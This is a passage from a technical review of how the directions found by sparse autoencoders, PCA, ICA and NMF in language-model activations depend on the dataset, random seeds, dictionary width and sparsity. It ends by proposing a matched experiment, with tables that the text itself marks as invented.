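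Other claims rest on labels, for example that a leading latent in the Pile SAE fires on line breaks in text about chemistry, or that SAEs trained on medical text have latents for particular diseases. Liu and Han also collected such labels for ICA components. Differences between labels are good evidence of different directions only if the annotators used the same text for both dictionaries. Labelling one dictionary on both datasets would give a baseline for how much labels change when the directions stay the same.

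The problem may be smaller for SAEs than the BERT result suggests, because every sentence has a score on a neuron or a random direction, while an SAE latent is zero on most tokens and may respond to a narrower set of contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied whole sentences at the final layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same effect.

### SAEs with random directions

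An SAE can have unfitted directions too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues set the decoder directions to random vectors and froze them, so training could change only the encoder and the biases. In a less strict version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector. In a third version, they froze the encoder instead of the decoder directions. The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text.

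Freezing the directions made reconstruction worse. With about 160 active latents, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85 percent of the variance, the softer version explained 79 percent, and the SAE with fully frozen directions explained 58 percent.

Scores on other measures hardly differed. In one test, a language model described each latent from its top examples, and a second model used the description to predict which passages activate the latent. Its accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of another type, BatchTopK, and 0.88 for the softer version. The researchers also tested how well a single latent could identify a concept such as a text's sentiment or programming language. At one sparsity level, both the ordinary SAE and the one with fully frozen directions scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

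This design would make a useful control for dataset dependence. Suppose two SAEs have the same frozen random directions, but one trains on web text and the other on chat. The matched cosine between their directions is 1 by construction, but their latents could still respond to different things because the encoders differ. Any difference in labels or reconstruction would have a cause other than the directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained on one text collection, so they did not make this comparison. The control requires identical directions in both SAEs, but one method they describe for drawing random directions uses the covariance of the activations, which would make the directions depend partly on the dataset.

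Their test on artificial data fits the explanation that the Pile SAE lacks a refusal latent because refusal is rare in the Pile. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions occurring far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. All four recovered mainly the most frequent directions.

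### SAEs on untrained transformers

The second control removes what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five variants of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model;
- the model at initialization, before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
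- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

In the control, a word has a different embedding each time it occurs, so the input has no consistent relation to the text. The other variants use inputs that are consistently related to the text, even when the embeddings are random.

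The main SAEs were TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active at a time, trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, based on the passages that activated that latent most. It then received passages with marked tokens and judged whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

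The untrained and randomized models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control, across model sizes and most layers. Reconstruction measures showed broadly the same pattern. Using ten times as much training data did not change the result for two of the models, and using other dictionary sizes did not change it for a third.

The interpretability score is evidently a coarse measure. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and 4 latents active at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but scored similarly on interpretability.

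Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents themselves differed, and measured how widely each one spread its activity over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token, and $\log 8$ for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise. Sampled latents from untrained or randomized networks responded to words such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", while one from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to phrases about economic development.

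Latents that respond to a single token are easy to explain, so they can raise an untrained network's average score. Only the trained model also had accurately explained latents that responded to many different tokens. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its later title emphasizes the metrics, and the paper states that it does not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

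### Why an untrained network has structure to find

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the input already consists of sparse features and random layers preserve them. If an input is $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, with sparse amounts $z$ and directions in the columns of $D$, multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\,\text{noise}$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the amounts remain as sparse as before, so an SAE can find the new directions even if the network has learned nothing.

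The other explanation is that random layers create or increase sparsity. In an experiment with artificial data, SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct sparse inputs than to reconstruct Gaussian inputs equally well. After both kinds of input passed through a small random network, the difference was much smaller. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. The experiments support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers.

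Many replies blamed the evaluation. In the online thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one quoted reply predicts that latents from random networks would look much worse on closer inspection. Another recalls that Anthropic had already examined such latents in 2023, using a one-layer model. Many of the latents responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and Anthropic's researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

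Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the broader objection that decomposing activations in isolation, with PCA as well as SAEs, is likely to find features of the activations rather than features the network uses in its computations. A commenter on the essay suggests changing how much of a direction is present in the activations and checking whether the network's output changes as expected. That would help to show whether the network uses the direction, but not whether another dataset would have produced it.

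### Principal components of an untrained network

A limited search found no ICA or NMF version of the test by Heap and colleagues, and only a small PCA version. The PCA version, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), used a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. At several layers, some principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5 percent significance level.

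These correlations were weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for the number of components tested. Without that correction, about one in twenty unrelated components would pass the test by chance. The example shows why it is risky to label components by searching for correlations, but it provides little evidence about where the components come from.

The same work measures more directly how much information is present without learning, using linear models trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Activations from transformer blocks with random weights still explained about 38 percent. The trained blocks did significantly better than the random ones by the final layers. For predicting the sentiment of film reviews, no layer of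 a trained BERT was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions. These linear models learn from labelled examples, unlike PCA or an SAE, but the results show that random layers can preserve much of the information in their input.

The algebra of a single random linear layer suggests that a fuller test would find that PCA depends on the dataset in untrained networks too. If the inputs have covariance $S$ and the layer has weights $W$, the outputs have covariance $WSW^\top$. New text changes $S$, so in general it also changes the principal components of the output, whatever the weights are. In the two-feature example, the directions at 0° and 60° could be the random embeddings of two words. The first component would turn by the same 46° when one word became rarer and the other more common.

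ICA would recover the columns of $WD$ from either dataset if $W$ is invertible and Comon's conditions hold. NMF is harder to predict because the ReLU that makes activations nonnegative also breaks the linear relation. Real transformers contain attention and other nonlinear steps, so the argument for PCA and ICA is only a guide to their behavior.

The token embeddings are a simpler case. In a model that adds no information about position at this stage, every occurrence of token $t$ has the same activation $e_t$. The covariance is then

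$$S=\sum_t p_t\,(e_t-\bar e)(e_t-\bar e)^\top$$

where $p_t$ is now the frequency of token $t$ in the dataset and $\bar e$ is the average embedding. PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs can all respond only to these frequencies, apart from sampling noise and random starts. Shuffling the words of a dataset would make no difference. Two datasets with different vocabularies, however, could produce different directions even if the network treated both in the same way at every later layer.

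Dataset dependence therefore does not require a trained network, at least for PCA. It remains unknown how much of the change in trained networks comes from token frequencies, since Heap and colleagues trained all their SAEs on RedPajama and did not compare directions across datasets. One could test this by computing $M_{\text{same}}-M_{\text{different}}$ for web text and chat in a trained network and in randomized copies of it. If the difference were as large in the copies, the statistics of the text would be enough to explain it. A larger difference in the trained network would suggest that learned features also contribute. Repeating the test with PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs would show whether the text's contribution depends on the method. Twenty randomized copies would be enough for a basic significance test, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or just under 0.05.

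## Separating sparsity from dictionary size and random starts

If SAE latents change more than principal components when both methods are fitted to web text and then to chat, that comparison alone can't show how much of the difference is due to sparsity. An SAE has a sparsity penalty and PCA has none, but the methods differ in at least four other ways: the SAE usually has many more directions, they need not be at right angles, a learned encoder computes their amounts, and training starts from random weights. Interactions among these five possible causes would make their effects even harder to separate.

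Removing the sparsity penalty would not turn an SAE into PCA either. Without it, an SAE with as many latents as dimensions and a suitable bias can reconstruct its activations from almost any set of independent directions. These sets all give nearly the same loss, so the result depends mostly on the random start. Two such SAEs fitted to different datasets would have very different directions, but so would two fitted to the same dataset. Reducing sparsity can therefore make SAEs differ more for reasons unrelated to the text.

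### Principal components and latents from the same datasets

A limited search found one study that fits both SAEs and PCA to each of several datasets, and none that does so with ICA or NMF. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into one vector. Gemini's vectors have 3,072 entries and Nemotron's have 4,096.

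They split 12 collections of questions, answers and passages into two mixtures, once by whether the collection was built from Wikipedia and once at random. A fifth mixture combined all 12 with a multilingual collection. For each mixture and model, they trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and computed all the principal components. They then counted the directions that could be matched one-to-one with directions in another mixture's dictionary at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, ignoring sign for PCA.

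Between 26 and 59 percent of the SAE latents had a partner, compared with at most 15 percent of the principal components (median 1 percent). PCA's result is more striking because several of the mixtures overlap. The Wikipedia mixture and one of the random mixtures share about 31 million embeddings, or 84 percent of the smaller mixture, yet at most 15 percent of their principal components had a partner.

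The threshold is strict for PCA, however. The squared cosines of one principal component with all the components of another mixture add up to 1, so a component matches only if a single partner accounts for about half of that total. When components with similar variances rotate among themselves, perhaps none of them will match. The count also gives the last component, which may carry almost no variance, as much weight as the first.

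Sampling noise probably explains only part of PCA's low score. For independent Gaussian data with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, a sample of $n$ activations turns component $i$ by an angle $\theta_i$ of roughly

$$\mathbb E[\sin^2\theta_i]\approx\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}$$

If the eigenvalues fall in proportion to $1/i$, the thousandth component would differ by about 30° (a cosine of 0.87) between samples of 20 million and 42 million, the sizes of the two Wikipedia-based mixtures. About the first thousand components should therefore still match if only the sample changed. Real embeddings are neither independent nor Gaussian, so this estimate is rough, but a median of 1 percent is far below a third.

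The size of the dataset effect is uncertain for both SAEs and PCA because the study did not take repeated samples of the same kind of text. Even the random division assigned whole collections to one side or the other. SAEs have a partial baseline because Peng and colleagues trained some Gemini SAEs again with another seed, which matched 87.0 percent of latents at 4,096 latents and 54.5 percent at 32,768. If the SAEs with 16,384 latents fall between these values, changing the mixture could have reduced the share of matched latents by anywhere from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points. For PCA, the reduction could have been anywhere from about 30 points to nearly 100. Latents were clearly matched across datasets more often than principal components were, but without a proper baseline for each method, we can't tell how much more PCA depends on the dataset.

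The result is still evidence against the idea that sparsity makes SAEs unusually dependent on their data. It also agrees with the result from the two-feature network, where changing the proportions of the text rotated the principal components but not the directions of an SAE with enough latents.

Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why latents would survive. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed features, which they call atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. Their theorem states that a sufficiently good sparse dictionary with $m$ directions recovers atom $i$ if

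$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. Dictionaries fitted to two datasets should therefore share the atoms that are common in both. The theorem requires the right level of sparsity, and any atom must sometimes occur without any other given atom.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the guaranteed number grows only with the cube root of $m$, which is about 25 for 16,384 latents, ignoring the constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. As predicted, latents in the real SAEs were much more likely to match if they were common in both mixtures. Taking each latent's frequency as the lower of its frequencies in the two mixtures, a randomly chosen matched latent was more common than a randomly chosen unmatched one in 84 to 93 percent of cases.

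### Dictionary size

Wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of them, compared with 42 percent for their smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M. These figures come from different networks, but the overlap also fell when they widened the SAE on Pythia alone. As they trained more SAEs, the fraction of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

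The Gemini SAEs allow a rough comparison of the effects of width and sparsity. The last column gives the match with an SAE of the same width that had 128 active latents.

| Latents | Active latents | Matched with another seed | Matched with 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 50.3% |

In the two smaller SAEs, quadrupling the number of active latents reduced the match by about 15 points more than a new seed did. In the largest, doubling it reduced the match by 4 points. Increasing the dictionary size from 4,096 to 32,768 latents lowered the agreement between seeds by 32 points, although the number of active latents also doubled. Dictionary size therefore seems to matter more for seed dependence than moderate changes in sparsity.

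Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on the same data. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Much of the disagreement between wide SAEs may therefore be about the directions that narrower ones lack.

Experiments on artificial data suggest two reasons why SAE runs disagree. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs on activations built from known directions. With 160 latents for 80 directions, the average cosine between latents and true directions was 0.95, but the average between runs was 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same direction. With 80 latents for 800 directions, the SAEs could not represent every direction, and the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

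These experiments tested seed dependence, and width may affect dataset dependence differently. Extra latents might reduce dataset dependence by making room for rare concepts, even while they reduce agreement between seeds. Peng and colleagues compared mixtures at only one width, so their study doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Does the kind of sparsity matter?

Results conflict on whether a sparsity penalty or a hard limit on the number of active latents gives more reproducible latents. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, using SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on 500 million tokens. Of the seven SAE types they compared, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest matched cosine similarities, about 0.80 for TopK.

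One proposed explanation is that the studies treat inactive latents differently. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose suggested this in a discussion of their paper. A latent that never activates gets little training and stays near its random start, so it lowers the average match. Suppose that 30 percent of an SAE's latents are inactive and match with a cosine of 0.14, while the rest match at 0.90. Its average is 0.67, lower than for an SAE whose latents are all active and match at 0.80. Leaving out the inactive latents raises the first SAE's average to 0.90, above the second's. The standard $\ell_1$ SAE in *Position* did have many latents that activated very rarely, and these contributed little to its score.

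The choice of settings may also matter. Song and colleagues tried several configurations of each SAE type and reported the one with the highest agreement between runs, which shows what each type can achieve but not how it behaves at a given sparsity. In their theoretical explanation of TopK's advantage, a sparse dictionary is unique under certain conditions, and an SAE that keeps exactly $k$ latents comes closer to meeting them if $k$ is right, though no one knows the right value for a language model. On artificial data with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, where they set $k$ to the true value of 3, TopK matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE.

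Gerasimov and colleagues provide a third comparison, on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
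| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The $\ell_1$ SAEs were the most stable, as in Paulo and Belrose's study, but they reconstructed the activations less well than most of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. That trade-off can't fully explain the difference in stability, because the $\ell_1$ SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same variance, yet 76 percent of the $\ell_1$ SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62 percent of the TopK SAE's.

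Stability also fell as TopK SAEs became less sparse, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. If sparsity caused seed dependence, allowing more active latents should have increased stability. Song and colleagues instead describe stability as highest at an intermediate level of sparsity. Too many active latents allow several descriptions of the same activation, while too few force the SAE to represent concepts inconsistently. An experiment that compares only two sparsity levels could therefore show stability either rising or falling with sparsity.

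### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues also looked more closely at which latents fail to reappear. In their main experiment, they compared each latent $d_i$ of one TopK SAE with the latents $d_j^{(s)}$ of 95 others and computed

$$\hat p_i=\frac1{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge0.7\Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Unstable latents activated less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. They also occupied fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of 59 to 65 percent of the size of the activation space, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents.

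Removing a set of stable latents reduced the variance explained by the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. More training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

In another test, the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a randomly initialized copy and kept the SAE's width, sparsity and training the same. Most latents then became unstable across seeds, so the agreement between runs depends on the activations as well as the SAE design.

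The unstable latents from web text and chat may span nearly the same space, in which case their low matched cosine would mostly reflect different choices of directions within it. If the spaces differ, changing the dataset has changed something that changing the seed would not. Gerasimov and colleagues used one text collection, FineWeb, so this comparison has yet to be made.

In *Position*, rarer latents agreed less between seeds: the average cosine between matched TopK latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Moving from web text to chat makes some concepts rarer and others more common, so it changes which latents are likely to agree between seeds. A fair baseline should therefore compare latents of similar frequency.

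### When the active latents change but the dictionary does not

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied instability that occurs without retraining. They kept each SAE fixed and added up to five adjectives to a noun in a short sentence that otherwise stayed the same, for example changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". If latents simply represented separate properties, adding "yellow" should have activated the yellow latents and left the shovel latents active.

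For 200 such sequences, they compared the set $F(t_0)$ of latents active on the bare noun with the set $F(t_k)$ active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives:

$$R_k=\frac{|F(t_0)\setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

Typically, 20 to 60 percent of latents were lost, and the share rose with each adjective. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but trends were broadly similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these had values close to zero before the activation function, rather than strongly negative ones, so the SAE had stopped detecting them, but there was no sign that the network was suppressing them.

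The adjectives also change the noun's activation, so some of the loss may correctly describe what the network does. Either way, the dictionary's directions stay the same, so a study that judged dataset dependence by which latents are active on a noun could report a large change between plain and descriptive text even with identical dictionaries. Matching latents by their activity, which Peng and colleagues did as a check on their cosines, can have the same problem, but they avoided most of it by running both SAEs on the same inputs.

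### A matched experiment

An experiment could separate these factors by using one layer of one network and changing one property of the method at a time. It could use GPT-2 Small, with web text, chat and code as the domains. Each domain would supply two separate samples of equal size, and every method with a random start would run from three seeds on each sample. The experiment should centre the activations by subtracting their mean, so that a shared average doesn't raise the cosines. It should also exclude the extremely large activations that can dominate the first principal component.

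The distance between two dictionaries is one minus their matched cosine. Let $D(P,Q)$ be its average over pairs of dictionaries fitted to separate samples of domains $P$ and $Q$ from different seeds, and define $D(P,P)$ in the same way for the two samples of one domain. The excess dataset dependence is

$$E(P,Q)=D(P,Q)-\tfrac12\big[D(P,P)+D(Q,Q)\big]$$

This is $M_{\text{same}}-M_{\text{different}}$ written in terms of distances. The baseline matters for PCA too, because when Fel and colleagues refitted PCA to different subsets of the same image class, the components were already about 0.4 apart.

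*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with SAEs for models that place images and text in a shared space. Corresponding directions were further apart between images and text than between independently trained SAEs for the same kind of input, so the excess was positive. For 65 human-labelled object types, the average distance between image and text directions was 0.511. But separate encoders process images and text, so the excess includes a change of network as well as of data. Lee and colleagues also paired latents by activity rather than by cosine.

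Methods with little agreement between seeds need one more reference point. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, compares its matched cosines with those of two random dictionaries of the same size. If $D_0$ is the distance between such random dictionaries, then

$$\frac{E(P,Q)}{D_0-\tfrac12[D(P,P)+D(Q,Q)]}$$

is the share of the reproducible similarity that disappears when the domain changes. The reference has to match the width, because a larger random dictionary offers more chances of a close match. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction has a cosine of about 0.11 among 768 random directions and 0.14 among 16,384.

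The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. Suppose an SAE with 768 latents has a distance of 0.28 between two samples of web text, 0.32 between two samples of chat and 0.45 between the two domains. Its within-domain average is 0.30, so its excess is 0.15. With $D_0=0.89$, it loses $0.15/(0.89-0.30)$, or 25 percent, of its reproducible similarity. The table adds results for PCA and a wider SAE.

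| Method | Within domains | Between domains | Excess | Similarity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 768 components | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 51% |
| SAE, 768 latents | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 25% |
| SAE, 16,384 latents | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 37% |

The wide SAE looks the most dependent on its dataset if we compare only the distances between domains, but PCA does once we subtract the baseline. The two SAEs have the same excess over the baseline, though the wide one's similarity was already lower, so it had less room to fall. In this invented case, a lack of sparsity doesn't keep PCA from depending on its dataset, and most of the wide SAE's instability comes from its seeds and samples.

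The methods can form a sequence in which fewer properties change at each step. PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and the narrowest SAE would all have 768 directions. Adding an $\ell_1$ penalty to semi-NMF changes its sparsity but not its size. With factors of fixed length, semi-NMF with this penalty has almost the same loss as a ReLU SAE, but it solves for the amounts directly instead of using an encoder. Comparing the two at equal width therefore helps isolate the encoder's effect. SAEs with 768 to 24,576 latents would then show the effect of width, and a range of penalties at each width would show the effect of sparsity.

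The same penalty can leave different numbers of latents active on different text, as it did for the Qwen SAEs. The penalties should therefore be set so that the average number of active latents is the same on each domain. For ICA, the main comparison should include only components that have converged.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
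| Fitting any basis creates dataset dependence | All methods with 768 directions have a similar, clearly positive excess |
| Right angles make PCA more dependent | PCA has a much larger excess than ICA and semi-NMF |
| Sparsity increases dependence | Excess rises with the penalty at fixed width, in both SAEs and semi-NMF |
| Sparsity reduces dependence | Excess falls as the penalty rises, while runs within a domain still agree |
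| SAEs have too few latents | Excess falls as width grows and the number of active latents stays fixed |
| Spare latents fit details of the dataset | Excess rises with width after reconstruction has levelled off |
| The learned encoder increases dependence | SAEs have a larger excess than semi-NMF with the same width and sparsity |
| Random starts explain most of the variation | A shared start lowers distances within and between domains about equally |

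A small excess can mean that the directions stay the same across domains, or that they are arbitrary even within one domain, as in an SAE without a sparsity penalty. Only the within-domain distance can distinguish these cases. The results should include subspace overlap and reconstruction on the other domain as well as matched cosine, because Loki performed consistently across calibration datasets without any evidence that its individual components stayed the same.

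The domains also differ in content, which could account for some of the excess. Adding two mixtures of web text and chat, one with 80 percent web text and the other with 20 percent, would help test this, because both would contain nearly the same features in different proportions. If the excess is large between pure web text and pure chat but small between the mixtures, missing content is the likely cause. If it is also large between the mixtures, the method's results depend on how common the features are.

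Testing every combination of six widths and four penalties on the three domains would require 432 SAEs, about four and a half times as many as Gerasimov and colleagues trained for their main experiment. PCA would need only six fits. A smaller version with two domains, two widths and two penalties would require 48 SAEs and could still test whether sparsity and width have separate effects.
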